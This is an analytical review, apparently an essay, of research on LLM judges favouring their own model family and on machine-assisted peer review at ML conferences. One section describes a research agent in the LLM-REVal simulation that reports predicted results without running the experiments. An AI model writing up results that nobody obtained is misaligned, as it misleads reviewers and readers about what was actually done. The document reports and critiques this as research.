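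This check is weaker than it sounds. The same four judges evaluate every answer, one from its own family and three from the others, so good and bad answers are equally common in same-family and cross-family judgments. This design already removes average quality, so adding any measure of an answer's quality would have left the coefficient nearly unchanged. A more informative test would be whether a judge's extra votes for its family go to answers that people reject, because the judge might detect real merits in its family's answers that the other judges miss.

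Predictability explains more of the same-family preference. Awuni and colleagues computed the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. Text from the judge's own family was more predictable, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. In a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length, adding the difference in predictability between the two answers reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still statistically significant.

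The 61% is not the share of family preference that predictability causes, because adding a variable to this type of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Shared training could also make a family's text both more predictable to the judge and closer to its standards. Nor did predictability fully explain judges' bias toward their own outputs. When Pombal and colleagues compared only texts that were highly predictable to the judge, judges on coding tests still wrongly passed failed requirements 1.48 times as often in their own work.

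### Does the choice of panel change the winner?

To see whether the bias matters in practice, Awuni and colleagues used the combined verdict of all four judges as a reference. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different result from this reference in 18.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

Not all of that is favouritism, because any change of judges alters some verdicts. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the reference in 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because its choices depended on the order of the answers.

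An experiment with three of the same families found a smaller and less regular effect. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, had large Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 judges compare story feedback written by smaller models from those families. With the writer held fixed, the Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and the Llama judge 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower.

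Some differences between unrelated families were larger. The Gemma judge gave Llama a win rate 5.1 points lower than the other judges did, so a lift of three or four points is within the range of ordinary disagreement. Many of the writing models had extra training for this task, which could have weakened the habits they shared with the judges.

### Commercial models and human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues took a different route to the same quantity. Their judges scored one answer at a time, and the researchers used human ratings to account for quality:

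judge's score = constant + leniency + sensitivity × human score + self bonus + family bonus + criterion effect

The family bonus applies only to answers written by other models in the judge's family. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 questions and summarisation tasks, and three trained annotators rated every answer on criteria such as completeness and factual accuracy.

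The Claude and GPT judges favored models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for length and when they dropped the weakest models. It also held when they replaced the human ratings with scores from judges of one family and tested for bias in the other three.

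The method depends heavily on the human ratings, which were noisy. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time because most answers were good. If GPT's answers are slightly better than the ratings suggest and every judge scores them higher as a result, the regression would count part of this advantage as a bonus from the GPT judges, because it has no term for the writer. Comparing judges on the same answers avoids the problem, because the other judges would raise their scores by the same amount.

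Pombal and colleagues used programs to check whether requirements were met, so they needed no human ratings. They also calculated their ratio for other models in the judge's family, excluding the judge's own work. On coding tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed requirements 11.9 times as often for GPT-oss-120B, which is in its family, as for unrelated models, though this ratio again compares small error rates. The two Claude judges made this error 1.6 to 1.7 times as often for each other as for unrelated models. On simple writing instructions, most of the family ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2.

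Llama judges showed unusually weak family preference in these studies. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found none, and the Llama lift was the smallest in the four-family panel. On medical questions, where Pombal and colleagues used a vote of five judges as the reference, Llama 4 judges were less likely to overrate models from their own family than unrelated models. The coding tests were an exception, with a ratio of 1.2. Family preference may therefore depend on how a developer trains its models, and a result for one family doesn't carry over to another.

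### The medical rankings

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues used the newest models. Eight models ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions, and judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31).

Like the four-family panel, the study controlled for quality by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. But without doctors' rankings, it can't rule out that models in a family simply share standards.

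The figure of 1.27 mixes self-preference with family preference, because the two judges from each family include the model that wrote the answer. Ansari and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two, but their published averages allow a rough split. Let s be the number of positions by which judges raise their own answers, compared with where other families' judges put them, and let t be the same for answers by the other model in the family. The family figure is the average of the two:

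(s + t)/2 = 1.27

The self-preference figure of 1.22 compares a judge with the seven others, one of which is its relative:

s − t/7 = 1.22

Solving the two equations gives s ≈ 1.4 and t ≈ 1.2, so on average a judge favoured its relative's answers almost as much as its own. If judges had treated their relatives like models from other families, the family figure would have been about 0.6.

Self-preference varied widely between judges. The two GPT judges placed their own answers 2.9 and 2.2 positions higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for the smaller Qwen model. Removing the five scoring criteria from the prompt left the average self-preference almost unchanged, at 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 positions, so they seem to favour their own answers even without being told who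 wrote them.

### From short answers to papers

The effect could differ in size for research papers. The four-family panel judged replies to chat prompts, and the predictability measure covers only the first few sentences of each reply. A paper gives a reviewer far more prose that might resemble the reviewer's own, but it also contains results, tables and experimental choices, which a competent reviewer should weigh more heavily than the wording. The panel's results don't show which of these differences matters more.

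The panel's models are also old, since all four families date from 2024. This is less of a concern because the medical study found a family effect in newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But the judges differ so much from one another that the size of the lift in Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2 is a poor guide to its size in current models.

The larger obstacle is that the panel's judges compared two answers instead of scoring one text. A slight bias can decide a comparison between two answers of nearly equal quality but might not change a score. An increase of 6.7 percentage points in support therefore can't be converted into review points.

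The medical study gives some idea of the difference, because its judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 positions higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower, probably because it is a strict marker. Averaging over all eight judges cancels out differences in leniency and leaves a bonus of about 0.17 points for a judge's own answers. That bonus is about 3% of the scoring range, or roughly a third of a point on a ten-point scale, whereas the shift in rank was 17% of the largest possible move.

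There are fewer scores for research writing. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored agents' explanations of how parts of a neural network work. The GPT judge gave the GPT agent's descriptions 0.48 and the Gemini agent's 0.60, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.58 and 0.67. The Gemini judge scored both agents higher than the GPT judge did, but the difference was larger for the GPT agent (0.10) than for the Gemini agent (0.07). The same-family lift on these scores is −0.015. On a second measure, task accuracy, the lift is 0.055. The choice of judge did not change the ranking of the agents much on either measure. Two judges are too few to establish whether judges favor their own family.

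Awuni et al. and Ansari et al. collected answers only from language models, so their results can't show how large a reviewer's preference for its own family is compared with a general preference for machine-written text.

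## A simulated conference with machine-written and human-written papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) simulated a conference at which human-written and machine-written papers competed. DeepSeek models wrote all the machine-written papers and reviewed every submission. OpenAI and Google models then scored some of the same papers, so we can check whether the DeepSeek reviewer gave DeepSeek's papers unusually high scores.

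### How the simulation worked

Li and colleagues took 100 human-written submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, such as code generation, hallucination and self-supervised learning. They gave each paper's keywords to a research agent, which wrote its own paper on the same subject.

The agent searched an index of scientific papers for related work, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, proposed ideas. The agent dropped near-duplicates, kept the top-ranked idea and planned experiments to test it. It then predicted the results instead of running the experiments because, according to Li and colleagues, running them would have taken too long and the models' coding ability was too limited. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the paper section by section in the ICLR template, and the agent deleted references it couldn't trace to a real publication.

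DeepSeek-R1 also played every role in the review. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, simulated authors replied, the reviewers scored it again, and an area chair (the person who oversees a paper's reviews) added a final score. The conference accepted a paper if its seven scores averaged at least 6. In one example from Li and colleagues, the reviewers gave 6, 4 and 5, then 6, 5 and 5 after the replies, and the chair gave 5. The average was 5.14, so the conference rejected the paper.

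These are good conditions for finding family preference, because DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, and R1 was partly reviewing its own ideas. However, R1 also wrote the authors' replies for the human papers, so every paper had some machine-written text in its favour when the reviewers rescored it.

Li and colleagues first tested the reviewer on 100 other human-written submissions, half of them rejected papers with human scores of 1 to 4 and half accepted papers with scores of 6 to 9. It predicted the decision correctly 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a 0.50 correlation with the human scores. The test left out borderline papers, so the reviewer's accuracy on ordinary submissions is probably lower.

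### Scores in the first round

| | Human papers | Machine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Higher score in the matched pair | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The remaining 8% of pairs were ties. The score gap of only 0.28 points (before rounding) on a ten-point scale led to a 29-percentage-point difference in acceptance because the scores cluster so closely around the threshold. If the machine papers' scores follow a bell curve, an average of 6.21 with 78% of papers at 6 or above implies a standard deviation of about 0.3, roughly the size of the gap.

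These figures alone can't separate quality, family preference and a general preference for machine-written text.

### Reviewers from other families

Li and colleagues repeated the first round on three of the ten topics with GPT-4o and a small Gemini 2.5 model as reviewers. The last column below is the difference between their averages.

| Reviewer | Human papers | Machine papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
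| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

Leniency drops out of the gap, which leaves three terms:

gap = quality difference + general preference + family bonus

The quality difference is the same in every row because the reviewers read the same papers, and only DeepSeek-R1 can have a family bonus. If the three reviewers have the same general preference for machine-written text, the bonus is DeepSeek's gap minus the average of the other two:

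0.26 − (0.18 + 0.35)/2 = −0.005

The scores show no sign of family preference. All three reviewers scored the machine-written papers higher than the human-written ones, and Gemini, an unrelated reviewer, had the largest gap. Replacing the DeepSeek reviewer with GPT-4o would have reduced the gap by 0.08, and replacing it with Gemini would have increased it by 0.09.

The estimate is imprecise, though, because each average covers only about 30 papers. Li and colleagues give no margins of error. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per paper, the estimated bonus could be off by almost 0.2 in either direction, so a real bonus of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed. A family bonus could also be hidden if DeepSeek-R1 has a weaker general preference than the other two reviewers. And because only DeepSeek models wrote papers, the experiment can't show whether the GPT or Gemini reviewer would favour papers from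 its own family.

Li and colleagues also used Alibaba's Qwen3 as a reviewer. They report its scores only for machine papers before and after revision and for human papers that kept failing, so we can't compute a gap for it.

### Did people agree with the reviewers?

Li and colleagues checked whether the machine papers deserved their scores by having people review the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. In these pairs, the machine papers averaged 6.5 and the human papers 5.68. The 13 annotators all had at least graduate-level training in computer science, and seven had reviewed papers before. Ten were volunteers and three were co-authors of the study. Two annotators judged each pair by ICLR's review standards without knowing which paper a person had written.

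The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of the judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties. According to the project's website, *LLM REVal*, the automated reviewers had rated the machine paper higher in all of these pairs.

This is decent evidence that the largest gaps were undeserved, but weak evidence that people prefer the human papers. The percentages correspond to 17 judgments against 10, with 3 ties, and 27 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time.

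Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps is a bigger problem. Random errors in the scores were most likely to favour the machine paper in those pairs, so we should expect people to disagree with the reviewer more often there than in a typical pair. A random sample of the 100 pairs would have been a fairer test of the average gap of 0.28.

To hide which papers were human-written, the researchers removed the figures and appendices from those papers, which probably made them look worse. The human-written papers might have won by a wider margin if the annotators had seen the full versions.

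### Invented results

The invented results are the most serious weakness of the design. Human authors had to report what their experiments showed, while the research agent could report whatever results it expected. A reviewer that trusts the numbers would credit the machine papers with strong results that nobody obtained.

This offers another explanation for the similar gaps. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini may all prefer machine prose, or they may all have favored the machine papers because of the same invented numbers. The formula above counts the second effect as a quality difference, even though the papers' results were worthless. The annotators read the same numbers and still chose the human papers more often, but with only 15 pairs this is weak evidence against the second explanation.

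It also limits what the simulation can show about systems such as ScientistTwo, which run their experiments. A reviewer might respond differently to these systems' papers, which contain real results, including disappointing ones.

### Style

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the reviewers' preferences, and the first is style. The machine papers were shorter than the human ones, at about 4,600 words against 5,500, with shorter sentences and longer words. They also repeated words less often, with distinct words making up 43% of their text, compared with 26% in the human papers.

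Across all 200 papers, those with more varied vocabulary scored higher (a correlation of 0.28), as did those with fewer subordinate clauses. But these correlations pool the human and machine papers. Machine papers scored higher, so any feature more common in them will correlate with the score, whether or not it influences the reviewer. Correlations within each group would have been more informative.

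Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which a language model rephrased human papers one paragraph at a time while keeping the content. The papers averaged 5.69 before rephrasing and 5.94 once the model had rephrased 40% of the text. That gain of 0.25 is nearly as large as the original gap between human and machine papers, and it can't come from invented results. However, the starting average was well below the 5.94 for all 100 human papers, so the rephrased papers were probably ones that had scored low. Such papers tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changes them. Experiments that change only the wording, with unchanged papers as a control, are better evidence of whether wording affects scores.

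### Critical topics

The second explanation is that the reviewers dislike critical statements. Li and colleagues counted words such as "bias", "risk", "attacks" and "limitation" in the abstracts. Human papers scored lower when they used more of these words, but machine papers scored higher. The machine abstracts kept a positive tone even when they used many of these words, so Li and colleagues suggest that the reviewers penalise negative framing.

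The evidence for this is thin. The word list also includes terms such as "sparsity", "challenging" and "performance drop", which are routine in technical papers that criticise nothing. Papers that document a problem may also score lower because they don't offer a new method. For example, Li and colleagues print a review of a paper on whether language models make unfair predictions from tables of data. The reviewers called the topic important but complained that the findings mostly confirmed known biases and that the paper proposed no new remedy. Human reviewers often make the same complaint.

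### Revising until accepted

DeepSeek-V3 then revised the rejected papers, both human and machine, up to five times in response to the reviews, so the human papers became partly machine-written. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for the machine papers. All the machine papers had passed after two revisions, while 5% of the human papers were still failing after five.

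The other reviewers were less impressed by the first revision of the rejected machine papers:

| Reviewer | Before revision | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

The other three reviewers raised their scores by 0.10 on average, a third of DeepSeek's increase. This resembles the result for ScientistTwo, where a second round of revision raised only the score from the reviewer that guided it. Chance probably also explains part of the difference. These papers were in the sample because DeepSeek-R1 had scored them low, and the other reviewers had scored them above the threshold from the start. Some of them might have passed if DeepSeek-R1 had reviewed them again without revisions.

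Li and colleagues also checked whether the revisions fixed the faults the reviewer had found. Two co-authors judged that 81 of 174 fixable issues (47%) had improved, though the counts in the paper's appendix imply 194 fixable issues, which would make it 42%. Either way, most of the problems remained and the agent had gathered no new evidence, yet DeepSeek-R1's scores rose enough for the average paper to pass.

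Li and colleagues argue that the human papers that never passed were undervalued, because one was accepted at ICLR 2024. But the real ICLR reviewers gave these papers about 5 out of 10, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the original versions 5.49. All four automated reviewers scored them below 6, so DeepSeek-R1 was not unusual. At real conferences, leniency is the more obvious pattern. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully machine-written reviews scored papers of every quality higher than human reviews did.

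### Abstracts by people and by models

The experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed avoids the problem of invented results because both versions of each text described the same finished work. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave their five models the full text of 100 scientific papers without the abstracts and had the models write new ones. They told the models to match the length of the human abstracts, because the models otherwise wrote two to three times as much. The models then saw pairs of human and machine abstracts, presented as if from two different papers, and chose one paper for a literature review. Each pair appeared in both orders.

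The researchers also asked human research assistants to make the same choices, six for each type of text, without telling them who had written what.

| Text and the model that wrote it | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Product descriptions, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product descriptions, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |

People and models disagreed most about the product descriptions. For abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's versions to the originals, so quality could explain much of the models' preference. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer scientific text that a model had improved, mainly because it was clearer and more exciting, although they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

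The models' extra preference for machine abstracts is therefore 17 points for GPT-4's text and 11 points for GPT-3.5's. The true figures may be smaller. In a 2024 version of the study, *AI-AI Bias*, the human assistants chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The 60% reported in that version includes the undecided answers in the total. Without them, the figure is 65%. If the published 61% was calculated the same way, the models' extra preference for GPT-4's abstracts is about 12 points. In the 2024 version, Laurito and colleagues called the result for abstracts inconclusive because models might write better abstracts than people. In the published article, they treat the remaining gap as evidence of bias but still describe the human test as small and preliminary.

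In Żatuchin's reanalysis of the same abstracts, models chose machine text 60.5% of the time when they had written it themselves and 61.5% when another model had, a self-preference of −1.0 point (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 2.7). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only pair from one family, and they favoured each other's abstracts slightly less than the additive model predicts. One pair is too few to rule out family preference, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company whose business depends on whether models share one taste. Still, the extra preference for machine abstracts in general was 11 to 17 points, several times larger than any self-preference consistent with the data.

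### A preference that does not depend on the author's family

Results from other kinds of writing also suggest that models from different families share preferences. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, a Gemma judge and a Mistral judge had similar preferences when comparing a very small Gemma model's summaries with human ones, although only the Gemma judge was from the same family as the model that wrote the summaries. The judges' preference for machine summaries faded as those summaries reused more of the human wording, which suggests that the judges were responding to differences in phrasing.

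Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 short stories by humans with 100 by five models. Human readers, who weren't told who wrote each story, rated the two sets similarly on nine of eleven criteria and preferred the machine stories on the other two. An automated judge, also not told, scored the machine stories higher on all eleven. On six criteria, including originality and creativity, it gave every machine story a perfect 5.

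The judge gave the same perfect scores to stories by all five models, so this result is better described as a general preference for machine-written text than as self-preference, the term Tutone and colleagues use. The experiment also couldn't have detected family preference on those criteria, because the judge had no higher score to give its own family's stories.

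## Machine-assisted papers and reviews at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML

Papers at real conferences report experiments that somebody ran, which avoids the main weakness of the simulation. But nobody records which papers and reviews a language model helped to write. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean inferred this from the wording of the text, then asked whether machine-assisted reviews are more favorable to machine-assisted papers.

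They analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR 2024 and 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and 2025, and ICML 2025. ICLR is the most informative because it also publishes the reviews of rejected papers, whereas about 95% of the NeurIPS and ICML papers in the data were accepted.

### Finding assisted text by its vocabulary

The detection method comes from Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, and relies on the fact that language models overuse certain words. In reviews for ICLR 2024, for example, the probability that a sentence contained "meticulous" rose 34.7-fold. From word frequencies in known human and machine text, the method calculates how probable a sentence x would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if a model had, Q(x). It then treats a document as a blend of the two and finds the machine share α that makes the following sum over its sentences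 as large as possible:

sum of log[ (1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x) ]

Sharma and colleagues call a paper or review "assisted" if α is above 0.15, meaning that the blend that best fits its words is more than 15% machine text, and "human" otherwise. At ICLR 2025, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews counted as assisted.

These labels are rough. Liang and colleagues designed the method to estimate the share of machine text in a large collection, and avoided classifying single documents because detectors do that unreliably. A single review has few sentences, so its α is noisy. The word frequencies also come from computer science abstracts and machine paraphrases of them, so they may fit reviews less well.

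The human group probably contains many assisted papers as well. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a commercial detector on the next year's submissions and found that 9% were more than half machine-written. Some of the increase since 2025 must be real growth, but 3.3% at a much lower threshold still looks like an undercount. Mislabelled papers tend to shrink any difference between the two groups.

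### The regression

The average ICLR ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, suggest favouritism at first:

| | Human review | Assisted review | Gain from an assisted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Assisted papers scored lower than human ones with both kinds of review, whereas the machine-written papers in the simulation by Li and colleagues scored higher. But assisted papers gained more from an assisted review. To estimate the extra gain while allowing for differences between research areas, Sharma and colleagues fitted this regression:

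rating = β0 + β1 × (assisted paper) + β2 × (assisted review) + β3 × (both assisted) + research area + noise

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. β1, human reviewers' rating of assisted papers relative to human papers, was −0.96. β2, how much higher assisted reviews rate human papers than human reviews do, was 0.25. The interaction term, β3, is how much more an assisted paper gains than a human paper when an assisted review replaces a human one. It was +0.376 (95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532), and separate estimates for each year were similar.

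A lift calculated as in the invented two-family table is half of β3, so 0.376 corresponds to a lift of about 0.19.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Adjusting for research area does not account for other differences between papers, such as quality. If the better assisted papers happened to receive more assisted reviews, their quality would look like leniency in the regression. Sharma and colleagues therefore took the 10,945 ICLR papers with at least one assisted and one human review, and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average assisted rating. They repeated both analyses on accepted papers only.

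| ICLR 2024 and 2025 | Gain for human papers | Gain for assisted papers | Extra gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, regression | 0.253 | 0.629 | +0.376 | < 0.001 |
| All papers, same-paper comparison | 0.244 | 0.340 | +0.096 | 0.058 |
| Accepted papers, regression | −0.051 | 0.082 | +0.134 | 0.30 |
| Accepted papers, same-paper comparison | −0.029 | 0.091 | +0.121 | 0.16 |

Comparing reviews of the same paper cut the extra gain for assisted papers over human papers by three-quarters. The gain for assisted papers fell from 0.629 to 0.340, while the gain for human papers hardly changed. So most of the original extra gain came from comparing different assisted papers, although the same-paper comparison also drops every paper that received only one kind of review.

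The estimates for accepted papers, often the main evidence that the effect disappears, are not smaller than +0.096. They are less certain because the accepted corpus contains only 164 pairs in which both the paper and the review were assisted. The confidence interval for the regression on accepted papers runs from −0.120 to 0.387, which includes the original 0.376. However, the general leniency of assisted reviews towards human papers does disappear among accepted papers.

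### Lenient reviews and weak papers

Sharma and colleagues base their proposed explanation on that leniency. They set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. For papers whose set-aside rating was 3 or lower, ratings in assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human ones. The gap nearly disappeared for better papers. Assisted papers were also more common among weak submissions, making up 6.2% of the lowest group and 2.2% of the group rated 8 or higher.

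Together, these two facts produce an interaction between assisted reviewers and assisted papers without any favouritism. Assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers regardless of who wrote them, and assisted papers benefit more from this leniency because more of them are weak.

The published counts allow a rough check of this effect's size. In the same-paper comparison, 52% of the assisted papers and 27.5% of the human papers were in the lowest group. If assisted reviews add 0.45 points in that group and nothing elsewhere, the average gain is 0.23 for assisted papers and 0.12 for human ones. The difference of 0.11 is close to the +0.096 the researchers measured. The quality mix can therefore account for the whole same-paper estimate, but its effect is much smaller than the 0.376 in the regression.

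Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, used a different detector on the ICLR 2024 reviews and found that AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper 0.14 points higher than human reviews did. The gap was 0.45 points when another human reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score. For ICLR 2026, Emi found that papers with a larger share of machine text received lower scores, while reviews with a larger share gave higher scores. Emi did not test whether the two shares interact.

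The leniency matters most for papers near the acceptance threshold. Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers with identical human scores and found that borderline papers with one assisted review had an acceptance rate 4.9 percentage points higher. In Sharma and colleagues' data, however, assisted reviews agreed with final decisions 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human reviews.

### Does the assistance cause the leniency?

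Reviewers choose whether to use a model, so the leniency may come from the kind of reviewer who uses one. Liang and colleagues found more machine-generated text in reviews that reported low confidence, in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in reviews by people who did not reply to authors. A hurried reviewer who hasn't found a paper's faults might give it a middling score with or without a model.

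*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. The conference had two policies for reviewers. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Sharma and colleagues had worried that this arrangement would lead to more weak machine-assisted papers being accepted. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a policy to reviewers willing to work under either, then compared scores on 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The average difference was 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

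The ICML experiment is weak evidence that assistance doesn't raise scores, because many reviewers ignored the rules. A commercial detector classed only 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. If assistance raised scores by as much as at ICLR, which is about 0.14 points on ICML's scale, a 13-percentage-point difference in use would change the average by only 0.02, too little for the experiment to detect.

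In an anonymous survey, reviewers reported a larger gap in model use between the two policies, with 22.5% using a model under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy. With a gap that large, the expected difference in scores would be about 0.09, just outside the confidence interval. Permitted uses such as polishing therefore probably add little to a score, and the leniency at ICLR may come from reviewers who let a model do more of the judging. The experiment compared policies, so it does not show whether reviewers who use a model treat model-assisted papers differently.

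### Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o

To find out how a model scores papers when no person intervenes, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences. The prompts included each conference's guidelines but did not instruct it to be harsh or lenient. For each paper, the researchers subtracted the average human score from GPT-4o's score.

| Conference and scale | Excess for assisted papers | Excess for human papers | Difference |
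|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, 1 to 10 | 2.248 | 1.623 | +0.625 |
| ICLR 2025, accepted only | 0.674 | 0.712 | −0.038 |
| NeurIPS 2025, 1 to 6 | 0.408 | 0.383 | +0.025 |
| ICML 2025, 1 to 5 | 0.774 | 0.759 | +0.015 |

The first row covers 60 assisted and 480 human papers, and each of the other rows covers 75 assisted and 300 human papers. GPT-4o was far more generous than the human reviewers in every row, and it seems to have been especially generous to assisted papers in the full ICLR sample (p = 0.002).

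The reason is *score compression*, the tendency to give papers similar scores whatever their quality. GPT-4o's average ICLR score was between 6 and 7 for weak and strong papers alike. We can see how this creates the difference by rearranging the subtraction:

difference = (GPT-4o's score for assisted papers − its score for human papers) + (people's score for human papers − their score for assisted papers)

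If GPT-4o had given every paper exactly 6.5, the first bracket would be zero. The second would be about 0.9, because human reviewers at ICLR 2025 rated assisted papers that much lower than human-written ones. A reviewer that ignored the papers would therefore appear to favour assisted papers by about 0.9 points, more than GPT-4o appeared to. If the sample resembles the whole conference, GPT-4o scored assisted papers about 0.3 points lower than human-written ones.

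Among accepted papers, human reviewers rated the two groups almost equally, so the second bracket is close to zero and the apparent favouritism disappears. Real papers therefore show the problem described earlier, where a narrow scoring range gives a false sign of interaction.

GPT-4o was stricter than human area chairs in deciding which papers to accept. Sharma and colleagues also gave it the existing reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for a final decision on each. It accepted 19.1% of the papers, while the real chairs accepted 46.5%. A pipeline that uses one model as both reviewer and area chair could score papers too generously and still reject too many.

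### Compression in newer models

Newer models than GPT-4o distinguish papers better, though still not as well as people. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers, split equally among rejected papers, posters and talks, which ICLR reserves for a small minority. All three models gave accepted papers a median score two points higher than rejected ones. None distinguished talks from posters, whereas human reviewers gave talks a median score of 6.5 and posters 5.33.

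Machine reviews also predict decisions less well than human reviews do. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human reviews and reviews that a detector had labelled as machine-generated. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average machine score 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

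The newest models may cluster their scores around a lower value. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers, on a scale from 1 to 4. Four leading models, including those two, used an extreme rating in 1.8% of reviews of a second batch of papers, compared with 19.9% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 18 of 22 papers a 3, and the later Opus 5.5 gave 21 of 24 a 2.

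Harsher scoring doesn't fix the problem with GPT-4o's scores. A reviewer that gives nearly every paper a 2 still separates weak papers from strong ones less than human reviewers do. If one group of papers is weaker than another, the reviewer will seem to favour the weaker group, just as it would if it gave every paper a 3.

### How strong is the null result?

If the mix of paper quality explained the extra gain, the gain should disappear among papers of similar quality. It didn't when Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately for each quality group. The interaction was about 0.1 for the weakest papers, about 0.2 for the strongest, and about 0.5 (statistically significant) for those with a set-aside rating of 5 or 6.

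The same-paper comparison does not confirm this peak:

| Set-aside human rating | Assisted papers | Human papers | Extra gain for assisted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | 2,595 | +0.038 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.082 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | 1,287 | +0.369 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and their average, weighted by the number of assisted papers, is only 0.05. The regression's result for middling papers probably reflects differences in quality within each group. A single human rating is a crude measure, and papers rated 5 can differ a great deal in quality.

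But the second table doesn't rule out an effect either. If the gap between assisted and human ratings of one paper has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error is almost ±0.4 points for 66 assisted papers and more than ±0.5 for 29 papers. A moderate bias in favour of middling assisted papers could easily go unnoticed.

The main text describes the NeurIPS and ICML results as null, but the appendix gives an interaction of +0.183 for NeurIPS 2025 (p = 0.031). NeurIPS uses a six-point scale, so relative to the range of each conference's scale, this is nearly as large as the 0.376 at ICLR. The estimates for NeurIPS 2024 (+0.281) and ICML 2025 (+0.085) were positive but not significant.

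Comparing reviews of the same paper gives an interaction of +0.269 for NeurIPS 2024 and +0.151 for NeurIPS 2025, based on 29 and 66 assisted papers. Neither is significant alone. Combining their p-values with ICLR's by Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.01. This is reasonable evidence of a small positive interaction across the conferences, but weaker evidence of favouritism, because the mix of paper quality can produce the ICLR interaction. That explanation fits NeurIPS less well, because assisted reviews there were hardly more lenient than human ones towards human papers.

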